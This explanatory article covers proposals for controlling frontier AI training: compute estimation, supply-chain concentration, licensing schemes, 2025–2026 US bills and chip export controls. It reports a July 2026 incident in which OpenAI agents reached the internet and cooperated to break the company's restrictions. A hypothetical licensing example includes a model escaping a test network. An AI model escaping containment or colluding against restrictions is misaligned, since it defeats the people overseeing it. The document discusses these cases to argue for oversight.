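# Controlling who may train frontier AI systems

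## How training compute can be counted and withheld

Control over AI training means deciding which organisations may build the most capable AI models, and keeping the means of building them from everyone else. These frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Only a few companies build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most proposals for control rely on controlling access to computing power, or "compute". A frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute to build, and the machines that supply it, unlike algorithms, are physical objects with owners and addresses.

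### What happens in a training run

Current AI models are neural networks. A neural network consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. A language model's input is text split into tokens, each a short word or part of a word. Before training, the weights are close to random, and so is the output. In a training run, computers feed the network a passage, compare its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. They then shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a file of finished weights.

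Almost all of that work consists of multiplications and additions, each of which counts as one FLOP (floating-point operation). AI chips perform vast numbers of these operations in parallel. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for drawing images, but Google designs its own type, the TPU. A cluster is a group of chips connected by a network fast enough for them all to work on one job. A data centre is the building that houses clusters and supplies them with electricity and cooling.

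Developers can't train a frontier model on a handful of very good chips, partly because the chips have too little memory. NVIDIA's H100, which analysts use as a standard unit for measuring the industry's computing power, has 80 gigabytes, according to the company. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 25 H100s. Time is the tighter constraint. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A single H100 running at a realistic pace would need about 8,000 years to complete a run of that size. Developers want the model within months, so they split the job among tens of thousands of chips.

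### Two ways to count the operations

There are two formulas for the compute in a run, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that measures trends in AI, covers both. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two FLOP. Tracing the error back takes about twice as many, or four, because at each layer of the network the computer has to work out how the error depends on both the weights and the layer's inputs. A developer who goes through the same data twice counts the tokens twice. Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, and the rule in Epoch AI's *Estimation*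 is to count only these active parameters. Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that they reach in practice. Chips fall short of that speed because data takes time to arrive from memory and from other chips, and because no job divides perfectly among thousands of processors. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs.

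Suppose a developer wants to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days on H100s, at 40 per cent utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so at that utilisation each chip delivers about 396 trillion. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. The developer therefore needs roughly 32,500 chips.

The peak speed is easy to overstate. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk, for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. According to the footnote on NVIDIA's datasheet, that figure assumes "sparsity", and the speed without it is half as high. Sparsity is a shortcut for networks in which a regular pattern of weights is zero, which lets the chip skip them. Epoch AI, discussing the same asterisk on an earlier NVIDIA chip, treats it as relevant only to running a finished model.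 The right figure for training is therefore 989 trillion, and anyone who uses the higher one will estimate half as many chips as the training requires.

Utilisation affects the number of chips needed nearly as much. The developer needs about 43,000 chips at 30 per cent utilisation and about 26,000 at 50 per cent. With Epoch AI's assumed overheads for servers and cooling, the 32,500 chips draw about 45 megawatts, as much as about 35,000 American homes.

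That is a large installation by most standards but a small one for a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025 (an H100-equivalent is the amount of any chip that matches one H100 in speed). The 90-day run would have occupied less than 2 per cent of that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the same date. A count of a company's chips can therefore show that it was able to carry out such a run, but not whether it did. The compute used in AI training runs has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to higher spending.

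The European Commission (2025) sets out the same two methods in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that developers may use either if the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer who knows how many chips it ran but guesses 40 per cent utilisation, when the true figure was 30 per cent, would overestimate its compute by a third, which exceeds that margin. Sources also differ on what to include in the total. PPC Land says the Commission includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller scale) and the generation of artificial training data, while Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately. One model can therefore have two correct totals, and a legal duty that begins at a fixed amount of compute might apply under one but not the other.

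### Four properties of compute

Training a model takes data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, and a government could in principle try to control any of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by nineteen researchers, five of them then at OpenAI, gives the fullest argument for choosing compute. It names four properties that compute has and the other ingredients mostly lack: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

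Large clusters are detectable because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, they need buildings the size of several football fields, heavy cooling equipment, construction permits and a large grid connection. They concede that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though at a higher cost. A bigger problem, which they also acknowledge, is that finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing. OpenAI's computing fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to company figures reported by Epoch AI. A satellite can find a site of even a fraction of that size, but it cannot show which 45 megawatts were used for three months to train one particular model.

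Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever possesses the chips can keep others from using them. Anyone who wants to compute has to possess chips or rent time on them, and the holder can cut off a renter. Two users also cannot use the same capacity on a chip at the same time. Published data and algorithms, by contrast, can easily be copied by anyone. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. But the power to exclude belongs to the chip's holder, who may be neither the government nor someone it can control. A government that wants to exclude users therefore has to act before the chip is sold, have power over the owner afterwards, or have a means of control built into the chip.

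Compute can be quantified because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds, whereas there is no good unit for talent. Measuring it is easy for anyone with access to the developer's records, which include logs of the training run. Outsiders without that access, such as a rival government, often have to infer the chips and the training time from press reports. Epoch AI classes such estimates, including its own for OpenAI's GPT-4, as "speculative", meaning that the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower.

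The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the same four properties and adds that compute is necessary for frontier AI. Because it cites the 2024 paper, its agreement is more a sign that the argument has spread than independent evidence for it.

### The firms at each stage

Concentration starts with the machines that make the chips. One Dutch company, ASML, is the only manufacturer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Sastry and colleagues note that the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Taiwan's TSMC is the main user of those machines for AI chips. It held a record 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC with 5.4, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits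 record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those shares cover chips of every kind, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 per cent.

AI chip design is a little less concentrated than people often suppose. NVIDIA had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs in 2023, but that figure excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. NVIDIA's share of all AI computing power is somewhat above 60 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* tracks AMD and China's Huawei as the other major vendors.

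A few very large buyers own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and that Google alone had about a quarter. Its data do not capture every owner. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

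A government could reach two of the leading developers through orders to about half a dozen cloud companies. But Google DeepMind gets its chips from its own parent company, and a supplier's check on its customer is less useful when both belong to the same firm. Supply may also become less concentrated. SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, increased its sales by 20 per cent in a single quarter of 2026, and a country that can make its own AI chips is less vulnerable to a supplier's refusal.

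### Deciding, checking and denying

Controlling compute involves three tasks that are often discussed as one: deciding who is authorised to train, checking that a given run was authorised, and denying compute to everyone else.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the compute would verify the notification before granting access to a large cluster. The board adds that such a system could grow into a licensing scheme, with registration required for large-scale access.

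In practice, a policy can accomplish one of the three tasks without the others. A licensing law without inspectors determines who may train but provides no way to detect those who train anyway. A ban on chip sales to a whole country denies compute to harmless and dangerous projects alike, without anyone assessing individual runs. Inspectors might reliably detect an unauthorised run but have no power to stop it. Evidence that one task is feasible is therefore little evidence that the other two are, yet people on both sides of the compute governance debate tend to shift between the tasks when they argue.

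Controlling training is also distinct from controlling release or use. Release is when a developer offers the model to customers or publishes the weights for anyone to download, and use is what people then do with it. Regulators in most industries concentrate on products and their uses, but Sastry and colleagues give two reasons to start earlier with AI. First, running a single copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far too few to spot, and once the weights have leaked or been stolen, nobody can find all the copies. Second, some harms could arise before release, while a developer is using the model internally.

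Both reasons concern the most severe dangers, and they are much weaker for a model whose worst misuse would do only modest harm. Hardware controls also separate training from use imperfectly, because the same chips do both. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half to serve its users. A company that cannot get chips can do neither, whereas a training licence can leave the use of existing models unrestricted.

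The main proposals differ in who would have the power to prevent training. Supporters of licensing would require developers to get a public authority's permission before starting a covered training run. Export controls keep advanced chips from named countries and their companies, whatever the intended use. Another proposal would require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities and refuse those not permitted to train. Some researchers would build the authorisation check into the chip, so that it runs at full performance only for authorised users. Advocates of an international agreement want states to limit training jointly and verify one another's compliance. Opponents of all these controls would leave training unrestricted and regulate what developers disclose and release.

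## Requiring a government licence before training

Supporters of licensing want developers to get a licence before training a frontier model because the model can be stolen, or do damage inside the company, before it is released.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gives the example of a developer that trains a model on a poorly secured cluster, from which a rival country steals it. A regulator who first examines the model just before release is too late to prevent the theft. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says that no AI company at the time met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute. That is roughly the level needed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

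AI systems did damage from inside a laboratory in July 2026. More than 1,000 AI agents (models set to carry out long tasks on their own) got onto the internet from inside OpenAI, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. OpenAI was running the agents to test their hacking ability, so a rule about what it may offer customers would not have applied. A training licence would have helped only if its conditions also covered such tests. The incident is better evidence for supervision inside the laboratory than for requiring permission before training, although a licence is one way to get that supervision.

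A government could also supervise developers without licensing them, by ordering them to guard their weights and contain their agents and fining those who fail. Smith again objects to the timing, since liability applies only after the harm, and for severe harms it may be better to make sure beforehand that the developer works safely. A licence would also let a public authority, rather than the company, decide when development must stop. Sanders's office notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised at some point to halt or pause development if a model outgrew their safeguards, but under those promises each company judges its own case.

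Another of Belfield's reasons for acting early is that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after they have released it. If dangerous abilities can appear without warning, a government that waits for proof of danger may wait too long. But the same uncertainty makes licensing difficult, because the regulator reading an application knows no more than the developer about what the model will be able to do. Both have to judge a model that does not exist yet, and much of the design of a licence is an attempt to deal with that problem.

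### From the 2023 proposals to Belfield's regime

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, was an early and influential statement of the idea. They wanted governments to set safety standards for frontier models, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, and they discussed licences as one means of enforcement. In September 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for AI law in which an independent oversight body would license advanced models. The framework was a short statement of principles and did not set out a licensing procedure. Smith, an analyst at RAND, examined possible procedures a few months later.

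Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, turned the idea into a sequence. He starts from four duties that governments had already begun to impose on frontier developers and tightens each of them over time:

- Developers notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later they must also submit a risk assessment, and eventually they may need the regulator's approval to start.
- They report how they protect their weights. Later they must meet fixed security standards, if necessary with help from the intelligence agencies.
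- They report large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers. Later, auditors receive regular reports on how the biggest sites use their chips, and inspectors may visit.
- They share the results of safety tests. Later, independent bodies run the tests, and regulators may decide on release.

The licensing regime depends on controlling access to advanced chips. Because these chips are scarce, a government can let a company build up a large stock of them only if the company submits to oversight. A developer that refused would not have the chips it needs to train a frontier system.

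Belfield presents this as a gradual path whose first steps governments had already taken. US President Trump undid one of those steps in January 2025 by revoking the 2023 executive order and its reporting duty. His later Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

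### Who needs a licence, and for what

Smith divides the making of a model into three stages: assembling the hardware, training, and deployment. A government could license each stage separately. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Alternatively, a government could require a single licence before any development, with conditions covering the model's whole life. Smith also describes a licence for deployment alone, with conditions on how the developer trained the model. This would be the lightest arrangement, but it gives up the main argument for licensing. If a developer let its weights leak during training, it would lose the right to sell the model, but the thief would still have the weights.

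A regulator that licenses training can examine the company, the run, or both. Examining the company makes sense for things that change slowly, such as security, staff vetting and who has the power to stop a run, but a run's size, data and expected abilities differ each time. Belfield would have regulators approve each run, and he expects the burden to be small because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, each once or twice a year. The burden depends on what counts as a run, however. Developers improve a finished model through many rounds of further training, and if each round needs its own approval, the regulator will be reviewing runs throughout the year.

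Regulators would usually decide who is covered by setting a compute threshold. Belfield proposes 10^26 FLOP, which had become a standard figure by 2024, and wants it to rise over time so that it still covers only a few systems. If the threshold stayed fixed while developers used several times more compute each year, it would soon cover companies well behind the frontier. Belfield concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but he uses compute because a regulator can know it in advance. How well compute identifies dangerous models is disputed.

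Critics object that licensing could protect incumbents. Smith, who favours licensing, warns that sprawling or overcomplicated rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies. Belfield answers that a company able to pay for a frontier run can easily pay for the paperwork, and that everybody else falls below the threshold. This is convincing for universities and small firms, but less so for a company about to cross the threshold for the first time. That company would face a regulator whose standards had developed around the practices of OpenAI and Google, and whose staff might well have worked there. Even if compliance costs only a small part of the company's budget, it may delay the company by a year.

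An application would centre on a safety case, an engineering term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Belfield proposes that the developer describe the model's expected capabilities and risks, its information security, and the plans for testing it, and that independent assessors comment. Smith's conditions would also require developers to test the model after approval, at regular intervals during training, again before deployment, and continuously once customers are using it.

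Belfield proposes stopping runs that break the rules and punishing the laboratory and the data centre according to their degree of fault. Losing access to chips would be a much heavier penalty than losing permission for one run, because it would also cut off the company's existing customers. A regulator might therefore hesitate to impose it.

### An invented application

This example uses an invented company, Larkfield, and an invented procedure based on Belfield's and Smith's proposals. Larkfield wants to train a model with two trillion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold. Larkfield needs about 97,500 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed to finish in 90 days, and it rents them from a cloud provider.

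Larkfield notifies the regulator and files its safety case six months before the training run. It cannot test the planned model yet, so it trains much smaller ones, all under the threshold, and extrapolates from their scores. It predicts that the full model will be able to exploit some known software flaws but will give a novice little help with a biological weapon. Larkfield has to show in the safety case that the run is acceptable despite these capabilities. It writes that only twenty employees can access the weights and that agents being tested cannot access the internet. An outside assessor thinks twenty is too many, so Larkfield cuts the number to eight. Inspectors then visit the data centre, and the regulator approves the run.

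The approval requires Larkfield to pause for testing at 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which it reaches on days 30 and 60. The first results match the forecast. At the second stop, the model breaks out of a practice network that should have contained it, and the regulator suspends the run for three weeks while Larkfield rebuilds the isolation around its test machines.

Suppose the chips rent for $2 an hour each. The cluster then costs $4.7 million a day, and three idle weeks cost nearly $100 million, compared with about $420 million for the whole planned run. Larkfield can recover some of the loss by using the chips for other work. The six months of review before the run cost it much less, since companies plan frontier runs well in advance and already assess the risks, as Belfield points out. The mid-run suspension is therefore the expensive part of the procedure, but it is also the only part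 that revealed something not predicted in the application.

Meanwhile, the cloud provider sends an auditor its records of chip use. The approved run should take about 210 million chip-hours. If the records show 280 million, a third more, Larkfield will have to explain what else it used the chips for. When training ends, Larkfield has to apply again before it can release the model.

All of this requires a regulator who can tell an alarming test result from a harmless one, which Smith thinks is the hard part. Companies and universities hold most of the expertise in machine learning, the federal government has little, and the science of testing models for dangerous abilities is at an early stage. He sees no obvious agency for the work. The Commerce Department knows chips and export controls; the Energy Department has the national laboratories, with their large computers and experience of guarding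 nuclear secrets; a new agency could concentrate on AI but would have to be built from scratch. Whichever body gets the job, he thinks its most important attribute may be speed. A regulator that is short of experts and under pressure to be quick will be tempted to approve applications with little scrutiny, in which case licensing would add little burden for developers but would not protect the public.

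### Reactors and pathogens

Governments already require advance permission for other dangerous work. Belfield mentions nuclear power stations, certain high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a power reactor. Under the commission's older procedure, it needs one permit to build the plant and a separate licence to operate it. The commission keeps inspectors at the plants and can suspend or revoke a licence. Laboratories that hold certain pathogens, such as the Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, must register with a federal programme, and the FBI screens anyone who will have access to them. A few kinds of experiment, such as making one of these pathogens resistant to a useful drug, need separate approval.

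The pathogen rules combine a licence for the institution with a licence for the riskiest individual projects, and an AI regulator could copy that structure almost unchanged. AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control.

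The comparison with nuclear licensing fails in two respects. A regulator judging a reactor application can rely on calculations of how the reactor will behave before it is built, but no developer can calculate a model's abilities before training it. Inspectors can also detect missing uranium by weighing the stock and checking it against the records, whereas a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Pathogens are a closer match, because nobody can be sure what an altered virus will do, and a stolen sample too small to notice can be grown into a large stock. Regulators of pathogens therefore put much of their effort into containment and vetting people, but they also work from a list of known organisms. No such list exists for AI models, and a compute threshold is a crude substitute.

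Another difference is that a reactor runs for decades, so its owner can accept a review that takes years. A developer may replace a frontier model within a year, before a review of that length would be finished.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley returned to the subject in September 2025 with S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to a summary by Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, the bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Their developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. No one could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

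The bill's requirement is weaker than the licence in the 2023 framework because it lets developers start training without permission and makes only deployment conditional. The bill also defines deployment as giving someone outside the developer's custody access to the system, so a company could keep using a risky model internally as long as it co-operated with the testers. The minimum fine of $1 million a day is also low. Larkfield's cluster costs more than four times that per day, so a developer in a hurry might treat the fine as a surcharge of about a fifth.

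S. 2938 defers the decision on permanent federal oversight. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a system covering standards, licensing and the monitoring of computing hardware. The bill's text on Congress.wiki includes potential nationalisation among the measures to consider if superintelligence seems likely to arise. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* recorded no further action as of June 2026. The idea also appears in a wider package from Sen. Marsha Blackburn, whose office's summary includes an Energy Department programme of the same name alongside measures on children's safety online.

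### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) would permanently ban one kind of system, temporarily pause a much larger group, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to supervise what comes after the pause.

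The ban covers both developing and deploying superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. They had narrowed the definition since the announcement three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from that time, included systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that this wording covered models already on sale.

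The introduced bill is still broad, because it also bans systems with "precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). How much the ban prohibits will depend on how the department measures these abilities. Researchers can get many language models to deceive somebody in a test, and if one such result counted as proof, the ban would cover a large part of the industry.

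The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the department's secretary would adjust every year. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold therefore covers models several generations old, and a company that wanted to fine-tune one for a hospital would have to wait for the pause to end. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised medical breakthroughs.

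The objection that regulators are slow is more serious here than for an ordinary licence, because the end of the pause depends on staffing the department. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty, while one who disliked the pause would have a strong incentive to fill them quickly and publish minimal rules.

According to Roll Call, after the pause companies would submit plans to the department before development and obtain its final approval before public deployment. Submitting plans amounts to a training licence only if the department can reject them; otherwise it is a duty to notify. The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. To do this, its inspectors would need access to data centres and training records,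 much as Belfield's auditors would.

People who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. For companies, the sponsors promise a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. A company willing to accept a penalty of $1 million a day could not ignore dissolution, and the engineers and managers needed to carry out an illegal training run would face the threat of prison.

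### After the November elections

When the sponsors introduced the bill, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, carried by the Los Angeles Times, 2026). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Sanders and Casar wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both chambers in November (*Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Common Dreams).

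The Democrats won both chambers. In its briefing of 18 November, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for laws on frontier safety but calls the scope and timing uncertain, because Trump keeps the veto. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". The two bills had gone no further than committee and will lapse when Congress's term ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.

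Milder bills have a better chance of attracting support. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. It would require audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports. The Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend a company's development or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Developers could train without first showing that the work is safe, as a licence would require, and the government would have to find a danger before it could step in. This would hinder innovation less than licensing, but it would do little against an unnoticed theft or an ability that nobody has thought to test for, which were the reasons for wanting permission beforehand.

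The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, attacked the Sanders–Casar plan on the day it was announced. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that better AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, that these benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative, and that safety work can proceed alongside development. Much of this applies to a ban or an open-ended pause but only weakly to a licence, because a regulator that approved most training runs after a few months would only delay the benefits. Castro is right that nobody has observed a catastrophe, but the escape of OpenAI's agents two months before the announcement had already shown that dangerous behaviour can begin inside a laboratory.

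His other argument, that China will keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stops, is harder to answer and also applies to licensing. A strict American licence would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, and if the dangers are as great as the sponsors believe, a Chinese model could pose them too. Casar acknowledges that people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement and, in the meantime, to use tools such as export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence.

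## Denying compute to named countries and their companies

Export controls put the burden on foreign developers. The US government lets its own companies train what they like and tries to keep advanced chips away from companies in China and other rival states. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set out both halves of this policy in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It promised to promote American technology worldwide for commercial use while keeping it from those who threaten national security. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.

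Supporters are most worried that a hostile government will have better AI than their own, for hacking or for designing weapons. They argue that licensing AI development at home makes this more likely, because every month of review gives the rival time to catch up, while withholding chips lengthens the lead. The United States can attempt this because TSMC and ASML rely on American technology, which gives it legal leverage over them.

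The policy offers no protection against domestic dangers, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Export officials decide on sales largely by the buyer's nationality and don't judge training runs, so a Chinese hospital and a Chinese weapons laboratory may well get the same answer. Belfield and the sponsors of the superintelligence ban also want export controls, but alongside domestic controls, whereas supporters of this policy claim that denying chips to rivals is enough.

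### From October 2022 to the end of the Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. That rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. NVIDIA slowed the connections on its best chips and sold the resulting versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and measured chips by total processing performance (TPP) instead. It also covered exports to other countries "for" a company headquartered in China.

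In December 2024 BIS issued rules targeting China's ability to make its own chips. According to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic semiconductor industry. Among other things, they restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

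The widest version was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It extended the licence requirement to the whole world, with light treatment for close allies and quotas for most other countries. It also controlled the export of weights for certain advanced models. Its purpose was to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Industry and several friendly governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

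Meanwhile, the administration loosened the controls on China itself. Since January 2026, Bureau of Industry and Security officials have considered licences case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP, such as NVIDIA's H200, shipped from the United States to China. Before that, they started from a presumption of denial, refusing unless the applicant gave a strong reason. The new rule capped the volume at half of what the seller supplies to American customers. According to the Federal Register (2026), the presumption of denial still applied to Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

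### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Data centres opened near China to serve this demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly on lists of the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

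The House of Representatives tried to close this route in January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would extend export law to the use of controlled chips through cloud services, but it has not become law. BIS nevertheless issued its own rule in November.

It is uncertain whether BIS had the power to do so. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had itself lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The law firm also sees a sign of disagreement within the government in the announcement, which states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS used a procedure that let the rule take effect on 19 November 2026, before any public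 consultation. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

### The 12 million TPP limit

The new rule, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, applies to the chips rather than to the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total.

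TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, so the product is the same. Adding up the TPP of all the chips available to the customers gives the "aggregate TPP" in the rule. BIS has not translated its limit into hardware, but the National Law Review article does:

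| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A data centre can therefore rent 757 H100s to Chinese customers without triggering the rule. At 40 per cent utilisation, each chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so all 757 complete about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in many licensing proposals, is 43 times larger and would take more than ten years at that rate. Training GPT-4, which Belfield estimates took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would take just over two years.

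The limit restricts smaller models more than these comparisons suggest. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in roughly two months. An H800 has the same TPP as an H100, so a cluster of that size has about 32 million TPP. A foreign data centre would now need a licence to rent it to DeepSeek. On 757 chips the same job would take about five months, so the rule would have slowed that run considerably but not stopped it.

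WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. That allowance was 26.9 million TPP, but it covered a year's shipments to one customer, whereas the new limit covers the capacity that restricted companies can use at one time. The new limit also doesn't restrict how long they can use that capacity. A customer can use 757 H100s for a year, which allows four times as much training as 90 days, without triggering a licence requirement.

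### Whose use counts

The restricted companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations). Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24. Both include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

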